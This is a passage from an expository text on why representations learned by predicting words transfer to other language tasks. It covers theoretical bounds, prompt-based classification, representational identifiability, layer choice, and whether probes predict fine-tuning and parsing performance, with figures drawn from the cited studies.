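The first term is the error from learning the sums from the earlier tasks, and the second is the error from learning to combine them. With 100 earlier tasks of 10,000 examples each and 200 examples of the new task, the two terms are 0.02 and 0.1, for a total of 0.12. Learning the new task from scratch has an error of about $d/n_2$, which is 5 here. Reducing that to 0.12 would take about 8,300 examples instead of 200.

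In an earlier bound by Maurer and colleagues, the first term shrank only as the number of tasks grew, no matter how much data each task had. They assumed only that the tasks were drawn at random from some distribution. Du and colleagues get a better result by assuming instead that the earlier tasks are diverse, so that their weights on the shared sums cover all $k$ directions about equally.

Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, extended the result to nonlinear tasks and gave diversity a number, $\nu$. In the same notation, their bound is roughly

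$$\frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{rep}} + T\,C_{\text{task}}}{n_1T}} + \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{task}}}{n_2}},$$

where $C_{\text{rep}}$ and $C_{\text{task}}$ measure how complicated the representation and the task-specific part can be.

Transfer can fail if the earlier tasks are not diverse. Suppose there are two shared sums and none of the earlier tasks depends on the second. A representation that gets the second sum completely wrong has the same training error as a perfect one, and no amount of data from those tasks can correct it. If a new task depends on the second sum, transfer fails. If the earlier tasks depend on it only weakly, say with weights $(1, 0.1)$ and $(1, -0.1)$, then in the linear case $\nu$ is 0.01 and the first term of the bound is 100 times larger than with $\nu = 1$.

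Du and colleagues note that their result also covers a single task with many classes, if the classes are diverse in the same way. A language model's task, predicting the next word, has tens of thousands of classes, although Du and colleagues prove the result for squared error rather than the loss that language models use. Each possible next word works like a separate task, with the word's output vector as its weights. The classes are diverse if these vectors cover all directions, which is nearly the same condition as in the derivation for "sofa" and "couch".

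Both sets of bounds assume that one representation suits all the tasks perfectly. They also require the earlier tasks' inputs to be similar to the new task's, or at least to vary in all the same directions. The bounds explain how transfer can reduce the number of examples needed if language tasks share features, but they can't establish that the tasks share them.

### Turning a new task into a prediction task

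In *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020) argued that many classification tasks amount to completing a text. For example, one can decide whether a film review is positive by adding "This movie is" to the end and comparing a language model's probabilities for "good" and "boring" as the next word. This comparison is a weighted sum of next-word probabilities, with a weight of 1 on "good", −1 on "boring" and 0 on every other word, so a linear classifier can do the task if it has the probabilities.

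They call a task natural if some weighted sum of the true next-word probabilities solves it with a small loss $\tau$ and no weight larger than $B$. For a language model whose prediction loss is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible, they prove that

$$\text{classification loss} \le \tau + \sqrt{\frac{2B^2\epsilon}{\gamma}}.$$

Here $\gamma$ measures how well the model's training text covers the texts to classify. If those texts make up a thousandth of the training text, $\gamma$ is 0.001, because in the worst case all of the model's errors occur on those texts. The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far apart two sets of probabilities can be when the difference in loss is small.

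The bound helps explain why adding a prompt works. Without one, the word after a review is usually something like "The", so the informative words have little probability and need large weights. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 1$, the second term is 0.14 if $B$ is 1. If the informative words have a tenth as much probability, $B$ has to be about 10 and the term becomes 1.4. With the hinge loss, one of the measures the theorem covers, a classifier that always outputs zero has a loss of 1, so a term of 1.4 makes the guarantee useless.

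Saunshi and colleagues tested the idea by training linear classifiers on outputs of the small GPT-2. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy on film reviews (two classes) and news articles (four classes).

| Input to the classifier | Reviews | Reviews, with prompt | News | News, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's vector (768 numbers) | 87.5% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.1% |
| Average output vector (768 numbers) | 83.3% | 87.3% | 84.6% | 88.2% |
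| Probabilities of up to 30 relevant words | 82.6% | 85.4% | 83.8% | 86.1% |
| Probabilities of one or two words per class | 78.7% | 79.1% | 75.4% | 75.1% |
| 768 random mixtures of all probabilities | 67.5% | 76.4% | 58.5% | 63.7% |

About 30 well-chosen probabilities did nearly as well as the full vector and much better than 768 random mixtures. This is good evidence that these two tasks are close to sentence completion.

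The theory is less successful at explaining why GPT-2's own vector works so well. For a model of this kind, the guarantee covers the average output vector in the second row, which is the average of the words' output vectors weighted by their predicted probabilities. To extend the guarantee to GPT-2's vector, Saunshi and colleagues assume a relationship that would make the average output vector a linear function of GPT-2's vector. In GPT-2, the best linear fit missed between 18% and 39% of the average vector's squared length, depending on the texts. Saunshi and colleagues also don't explain why GPT-2's vector gave higher accuracy than the average output vector in every column.

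Their work concerns whole texts, but some grammatical properties can also be inferred from predictions of the next word. After "The keys to the cabinet", the difference between the probabilities of "are" and "is" indicates whether the subject is singular or plural. There is no obvious completion that would indicate distances in a parse tree, so this argument offers less support for structural probes.

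Wang's theory comes closer to probing for parts of speech, because it concerns a label for a single word. In "traveled to Jordan", other place names would fit the last position too, and their combined probability is evidence that "Jordan" names a place here. Let $h$ be the vector for the context and $E_v$ the output vector of word $v$. If the $m$ words in a class all have vectors close to their average $\bar{E}$, then

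$$\log \sum_{v} e^{E_v \cdot h} \approx \bar{E} \cdot h + \log m.$$

The right-hand side has the form of one class's score in a linear probe, with $\bar{E}$ as its weights and $\log m$ as its constant. Prediction gives words with similar contexts similar vectors, which makes the class easy for a linear probe to find.

Wang's bound on the probe's error has four parts: the limited number of labelled examples, the language model's prediction error, the spread of the vectors within a class, and any mismatch between the labels and the evidence from the context. More labelled data reduces only the first. Nouns range from "dog" to "justice", so their vectors are probably too spread out for the bound to guarantee a low error. Linear probes still identify nouns easily, perhaps because nouns need to share only a few directions. Wang's probe receives only the context, whereas the vectors in most probing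 studies also reflect the word itself.

### Properties that don't matter for the first task

If two words are perfectly interchangeable, the exact derivation gives them the same vector, so no probe could determine from it which word has more letters or which came into English from French. Similarly, Gupta and colleagues couldn't predict alphabetical country codes from word2vec vectors, perhaps because the codes have little to do with the words that appear near a country's name.

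Networks nevertheless often keep information they don't need. In Ravichander and colleagues' artificial task, this was probably because nothing in training removed it. Rofin and colleagues found another reason by training a transformer on randomly generated games of Othello. The model predicted legal moves from the moves so far, and the researchers used linear probes to try to recover what was on each square. Some squares don't affect which moves are legal next. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for how much each kind of training signal contributed to representing these squares and the others.

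| Training signal | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

The direct signal made no clear contribution for squares that don't affect the next move, but the other two signals did. Probes could therefore recover these squares better than chance, though less accurately than squares that mattered immediately. A square that doesn't affect the next move may still matter later in the game or at the same stage of another game. None of the three signals would favour a usable encoding of a property that never matters, so any transfer would depend on what happened to be left over from the input.

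### Does transfer need the categories that linguists use?

These arguments don't require a network to have a separate value, or even a separate direction, for "noun" or "plural". Suppose one network stores grammatical number as $a$ and tense as $b$, while another stores $a + b$ and $a - b$. A linear probe can recover grammatical number from the second network by adding the two values and halving their sum, so both networks are equally useful for a new linear task.

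A theorem in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) makes this point more general. Take two models that give every word the same probability in every context, and let $f(x)$ and $f'(x)$ be their last vectors for context $x$. In the first model, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of words $y_i$ and $y_0$ is $f(x) \cdot (g(y_i) - g(y_0))$, where $g$ gives a word's output vector. The proof in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) chooses as many words $y_i$ as there are dimensions, so that these differences are linearly independent, and makes them the columns of a matrix $L$. The second model's differences for the same words form $L'$. Since the probabilities are equal, $L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x)$, and therefore

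$$f(x) = (L^\top)^{-1} L'^\top f'(x).$$

If the context vectors span the space too, this map is invertible. For next-word predictors, *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) describes the condition as an output step that is, in a sense, full rank. A real model probably meets it, because it has far more words than dimensions.

A linear probe can absorb such a map into its own weights, so two models that make the same predictions support exactly the same linear probes on their last vectors, apart from the effect of any penalty on large weights. The cosines and distances between vectors can still differ across the two models, because a linear map can stretch some directions more than others. Wang argues that a network which applies the same layers repeatedly should tend toward representations without extreme stretching, but even that would not determine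 the axes.

The theorem covers only the vectors just before the final softmax, as *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) points out. Two models could make identical predictions and still encode syntax differently in their middle layers, where probes usually find it most easily.

Linguists' categories may still appear in a network's representations, because linguists partly rely on the same evidence about how words are used. One traditional test for whether a word is a noun is whether it can replace other nouns in a sentence, and similar groupings help a network predict text. The case is weaker for dependency trees, where the right analysis is often a matter of convention. In "expect him to eat", for example, "him" can be treated as the object of "expect" or the subject of "eat". A network could predict text equally well without encoding one analysis rather than the other,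 and a probe might recover either one from its vectors.

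## How well do these representations transfer in practice, and can probes predict it?

Representations learned by predicting words transfer well to many other language tasks, especially when the network was trained on a lot of text. The most useful representations often come from a middle layer rather than the last. Probes can help researchers choose between networks without training each one fully, but further training can change the ranking because a probe measures only the network's current state. In one parsing test, a network that the probe consistently ranked low produced the best parser in four of nine languages.

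### Frozen and fine-tuned networks

A linear probe on a frozen network is a small transfer experiment. The network learned its vectors by predicting words, and the probe tests how useful they are for another task. Sometimes they are good enough for practical use. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a linear probe on BERT beat the best earlier systems at detecting grammatical errors and identifying the roles of prepositions. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) describes probes that work as classifiers inside a language model already in use. Each probe combines the vectors of a text's tokens within each layer, then combines the layers. Because it reuses vectors the model already computes, it needs far fewer parameters than a separate classifier.

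The main alternative is fine-tuning, which trains the new output step and the network together, starting from the weights the network already has. If $L$ is the average loss on the new task and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, the two methods solve

$$\text{frozen: } \min_{W,b} L(W, b, \theta), \qquad \text{fine-tuned: } \min_{W,b,\theta} L(W, b, \theta).$$

Fine-tuning can change the layers so that they compute whatever the output step needs, which is why probing studies keep the network frozen.

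Fine-tuning also takes more computing time than probing. In *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022) needed about 30 hours on a GPU to fine-tune for six tasks. Probing all 12 layers for seven properties took 0.7 hours on a GPU to store the vectors and 1.3 hours on a CPU to train the probes.

A third option is to keep the network frozen and train a larger model on top of it. Liu and colleagues replaced the linear probe with a two-layer LSTM and a perceptron, which raised ELMo's score on recognizing names from 82.85 to 90.05, close to the score of the best earlier system.

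### One network for several tasks

Systems for labelling text once relied on features that researchers designed by hand for each task. They often took another system's output as input, so its errors carried over. In *A Unified Architecture for Natural Language Processing*, Collobert and Weston (2008) instead trained one network on several tasks at once. These included tagging parts of speech, chunking (dividing a sentence into short phrases), finding names, and labelling semantic roles, such as who ate and what was eaten in "John ate the apple". The tasks shared a table of word vectors, but each had its own later layers. They trained on the tasks in turn, updating the weights after one random example from each.

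One of the tasks needed no labels. The network received windows of 11 words from Wikipedia and learned to score a real window $s$ higher than a copy $s^w$ whose middle word had been swapped for a random word $w$. The loss for each pair was

$$\max\left(0,\ 1 - f(s) + f(s^w)\right),$$

where $f$ is the network's score. If the real window scores 2 and the altered one 1.5, the loss is 0.5. It is zero once the real window leads by at least 1. Collobert and Weston called this a language model, although it doesn't compute probabilities.

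With vectors of 50 numbers, the network mislabelled the semantic roles of 17.33% of words when it trained on that task alone. Adding part-of-speech tagging lowered the error to 16.57%, and adding the language model instead lowered it to 14.30%. An earlier method that used parse trees had an error of 16.54%. Adding tagging, chunking and named-entity recognition to the language model did not lower the error further, leaving it at 14.44%.

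Collobert and Weston concluded that learning tasks together helps, but the new text probably helped more than combining the tasks. Tagging, chunking and recognising names only added labels to much the same newspaper articles, while the language model had trained on 631 million words of Wikipedia. The next most useful task, recognising related words from the dictionary database WordNet, also brought in information from outside the articles and lowered the error to 15.17%.

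Three years later, Collobert, Weston and colleagues tested the two effects separately in *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (2011). They first trained networks only on labelled text. A network trained this way to label semantic roles learned word vectors with nearly random neighbours. Vectors learned from Wikipedia were far better organised, as the three nearest neighbours of four words show.

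| Word | Labelled text only | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| France | persuade, faw, Blackstock | Austria, Belgium, Germany |
| Xbox | decadent, divo, verus | Amiga, PlayStation, MSX |
| reddish | widescreen, antica, shabby | greenish, bluish, pinkish |
| scratched | odd, Anchieta, emigration | nailed, smashed, punched |

The table of vectors held 5 million numbers, and most words were too rare in the labelled text to train their vectors properly. The most common 15% of words made up about 90% of the text.

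The researchers then started the labelled training from vectors learned on 852 million words of Wikipedia and Reuters news. The scores are accuracy for part-of-speech tagging and F1, which combines precision and recall, for the other tasks.

| | Parts of speech | Chunks | Names | Semantic roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled words for training | 912,344 | 211,727 | 203,621 | 950,028 |
| Labelled text only | 96.37 | 90.33 | 81.47 | 70.99 |
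| Starting from learned vectors | 97.20 | 93.63 | 88.67 | 74.15 |
| Comparison system | 97.24 | 94.29 | 89.31 | 77.92 |

The learned vectors closed 39% of the gap to a perfect score for names and 34% for chunks, but only 23% for parts of speech and 11% for semantic roles. The two tasks with the least labelled text gained most, as the theory of shared features predicts. Semantic roles also depend heavily on sentence structure, which vectors for single words can't provide.

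The match between the training and test texts also mattered. Adding Reuters news to the Wikipedia training text raised the score on the names test, which consisted of Reuters articles, by 1.1 points and the other scores by at most 0.3.

Adding joint training on the tasks changed the scores by no more than about half a point in either direction, and Collobert and colleagues acknowledged that it brought little or no improvement. The benefit therefore came almost entirely from unlabelled text. Because the labelled training could fine-tune the word vectors, these scores don't show how well the vectors would have done if frozen.

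### Which first task transfers best?

Liu and colleagues compared pretraining tasks under more controlled conditions. They trained networks with ELMo's architecture on the text of the Penn Treebank, each on one of twelve tasks. Eleven tasks used labels, and the twelfth was predicting the next and previous words. They then froze each network and trained linear probes for nine target tasks. The table gives average scores for some of the networks. The last column gives the scores for a probe on a weighted mixture of the layers.

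| First task | Lowest layer, no context | First context layer | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | 66.53 | 65.91 | 66.49 |
| Types of dependency link | 56.15 | 64.41 | 66.07 |
| Supertags | 56.70 | 64.45 | 66.06 |
| Parts of speech | 56.21 | 63.86 | 65.13 |
| Conjuncts | 50.24 | 49.93 | 56.92 |
| None (random weights) | 52.14 | 39.26 | 54.42 |
| Predicting words, 800 million words of text | 64.40 | 79.05 | 78.90 |

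When the first training used the same text, predicting words gave the best average, but with the mixture it led the best labelled task by only 0.4 points. For an individual target, a closely related first task was usually better. The best first task for identifying types of dependency link in web text was the same task on newspaper text. Supertagging, chunking and several other grammatical tasks also worked better than predicting words for this target.

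Word prediction led because of its lowest layer, where it scored about ten points higher than every labelled task. Its context layers added nothing to the average. The small Treebank evidently had enough text to learn which words are alike, but not to learn a generally useful way of combining them. With 800 million words, the lowest layer was slightly worse, but the first context layer gained 13 points. The extra text therefore helped almost entirely by improving how the network used context.

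The amount of training text mattered even more than training on the target task. A network trained on the Treebank's part-of-speech tags reached 90.75% on web text, while the ELMo trained on 800 million words without tags reached 95.61%. A labelled task might do as well with that much text, but nobody has annotated 800 million words by hand. Word prediction can use any text, which matters more in practice than its narrow lead on equal data.

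### Which layer transfers best?

In the LSTM versions of ELMo, the first context layer transferred best on most tasks. Liu and colleagues suspected that higher layers specialise in predicting words. To test this, they froze the network and trained a new word-prediction step on each layer. Higher LSTM layers predicted words better but did worse on the probing tasks.

No single transformer layer was best for every task. In the larger BERT, which has 24 layers, probes did best at layer 16 for predicting supertags, layer 19 for detecting grammatical errors, and layer 21 for deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing. At the last layer, the supertag score was 6.6 points below its peak. A mixture of layers beat the best single layer on most tasks.

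Newer models show a similar pattern on whole texts. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba, which isn't a transformer, on 32 tasks such as classifying texts, grouping them and comparing their meanings. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last layer, by an average of 2 to 16 percentage points. Choosing the best of many layers after seeing the scores guarantees some improvement, but is unlikely to explain a gain of 16 points.

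They also looked for signs of a good layer that require no labels. One is how widely the vectors of a text's tokens spread out. If $\lambda_i$ is the total squared length of the vectors along their $i$-th main direction, the entropy is

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}.$$

Four vectors of equal length at right angles to each other have entropy $S = \log 4 = 1.39$, and four identical vectors have entropy 0. In Pythia, entropy dipped in the middle layers, and entropy and several other measures were strongly related to task scores.

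That relationship is weaker evidence than it seems, because neighbouring layers are similar and any two quantities that change smoothly with depth are likely to correlate within one network. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia, lower entropy went with better performance, although under part of the paper's theory higher entropy goes with more robust representations. The measures that correlated best with performance also differed between Pythia and BERT. A researcher would therefore need some labelled results to know which measure to use and whether to look for high or low values.

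Skean and colleagues attribute the compression in the middle layers to training that predicts what comes next. Their evidence is a comparison of five image transformers, in which AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image, did best at its middle layers, while the other four improved all the way to the last layer. But next-item prediction can't fully explain why middle layers transfer better, because BERT, which predicts hidden words from the context on both sides, also had better intermediate layers. Two of the image models that improved to the last layer, BEiT and MAE, are trained much like BERT, by filling in hidden patches.

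*Reading Between the Layers* (2026) suggests that the best layer depends on the network, the task, the training objective and how researchers turn many token vectors into one. In encoders trained to bring matching sentences together, the most useful information was near the last layer when researchers took a single token's vector, but in early layers when they averaged all the tokens. The paper's method for choosing a layer without labels worked better than using the last layer. It also worked better than a label-trained mixture of layers where the two could be compared.

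A fixed rule for choosing a vector can also work. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) compares vectors from different steps within each transformer layer, as well as from different layers. For all but one of the language models, the best vector came from a layer's second normalisation step, which rescales the numbers partway through the layer. The layer's final output, the usual choice, was never best. The rule of taking the normalised vector 60% of the way up the network gave larger gains over the last layer in larger models of the same family.

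For linguistic properties, the exact layer may matter little. *ChronoLens* (2026), a study of language change, compared three depths in each of four models, including Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Averaged over four kinds of linguistic property and five languages, the best and second-best depths differed in selectivity by only 0.002 to 0.026. The method in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) selects several layers instead of one. In a multilingual test, it selected layer 6 and the last layer for every language.

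### Can a probe pick the best parser?

Parser builders can choose from many pretrained networks, but fine-tuning them all takes a lot of compute. In *Sort by Structure*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022) tested whether a probe could be used to choose one. Their DepProbe adds a second matrix to the structural probe, which scores how likely each word is to be the root or to have a given type of link to its head. The structural probe's original matrix gives an undirected tree, the most likely root determines the direction of every link, and the second matrix gives the link types.

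They tested nine languages, including Arabic, Finnish, Korean and Ancient Greek, each with three multilingual networks and one to three made for that language. For each of the 46 combinations of network and language, they compared the probe's labeled attachment score with that of a fully fine-tuned parser. The probe trained as few as 190,000 parameters, while the largest network had 583 million.

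The two rankings had a weighted rank correlation $\tau_w$ of 0.58, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking. The researchers converted this into the chance of choosing the better of two combinations:

$$\frac{\tau_w + 1}{2} = \frac{0.58 + 1}{2} = 0.79.$$

This 79% is less useful than it sounds, because the ranking mixes languages. The 46 combinations form 1,035 pairs, of which fewer than 100 compare networks for the same language. Nobody building a parser needs to make the other comparisons, such as a Finnish network against a Chinese one. The probe's results correctly reflect that some languages are harder to parse than others, which raises the 79% without helping anyone choose a network. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues report that the probe also ranked networks well within each language, but the 79% doesn't measure that separately.

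RemBERT, a multilingual network with 32 layers, was the main exception. The probe always ranked it low, yet after fine-tuning it was the best choice for four of the nine languages and beat the other two multilingual networks in seven. Without RemBERT, $\tau_w$ rose to 0.78, which corresponds to making the right choice 89% of the time.

To test whether RemBERT encoded trees in a form that a linear probe couldn't extract, the researchers trained the full nonlinear parser on top of the frozen networks. RemBERT still came last of the three multilingual networks in eight languages, with Ancient Greek the exception. Its average score was 50%, compared with 57% for XLM-R and 63% for multilingual BERT. The probe's result was therefore correct for the frozen network, and RemBERT's advantage appeared only when fine-tuning changed its weights.

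Müller-Eberstein and colleagues suspect that the cause is RemBERT's unusual use of separate word vectors for input and output. They also note that RemBERT has more parameters to adjust than the other networks. Their comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, because none of the other networks had separate input and output vectors. Either way, a probe on the frozen network can't measure how much the network will improve with training.

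DepProbe's success is compatible with Agarwal and colleagues' finding that tree scores barely predict BLiMP accuracy. DepProbe itself tests parsing, and it predicted how well networks would parse. BLiMP instead tests choosing between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence. A network may do this well even if a tree can't easily be extracted from its representations.

### Predicting results on other tasks

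Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz tried to use probes to predict how well networks would do on different tasks after fine-tuning. They probed for seven properties, such as tense, the subject's number and the depth of the parse tree. The six fine-tuning tasks included judging whether a review is positive and whether two sentences are paraphrases. They used 25 networks with 12 layers each. Five were standard networks, such as RoBERTa and DeBERTa, and the other 20 were copies of four of these, damaged by further training on scrambled Wikipedia text.

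Probing each network for seven properties at 12 layers gave 84 scores. For each task, a linear regression used three of these scores to predict the network's accuracy after fine-tuning. With the best three scores, the prediction error was between 42% and 81% smaller than with random numbers as inputs. The reduction was smallest for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

These figures are probably too high. There are 95,284 ways to choose three scores out of 84, and the researchers reported the best combination for each task, using only 25 networks. Some combination would have fitted well by chance, and the researchers did not run an equivalent search on the baseline of random numbers. When they repeated the test with a third of the probing data, only two of the 18 chosen scores stayed the same. Using one property at all 12 layers requires no such search, and it still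 gave a useful signal, reducing the error by 38–43% on average, depending on the property. But for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, five of the seven properties reduced the error by less than 7%, and one increased it.

The damaged copies also make the task easier. Training on scrambled text presumably lowers both probe scores and fine-tuned accuracy, so a regression can predict accuracy well just by detecting damage. That would help developers notice when training has gone wrong, but not choose between RoBERTa and DeBERTa. A fairer test would choose the three probe scores using some families of networks and then predict results for other families.
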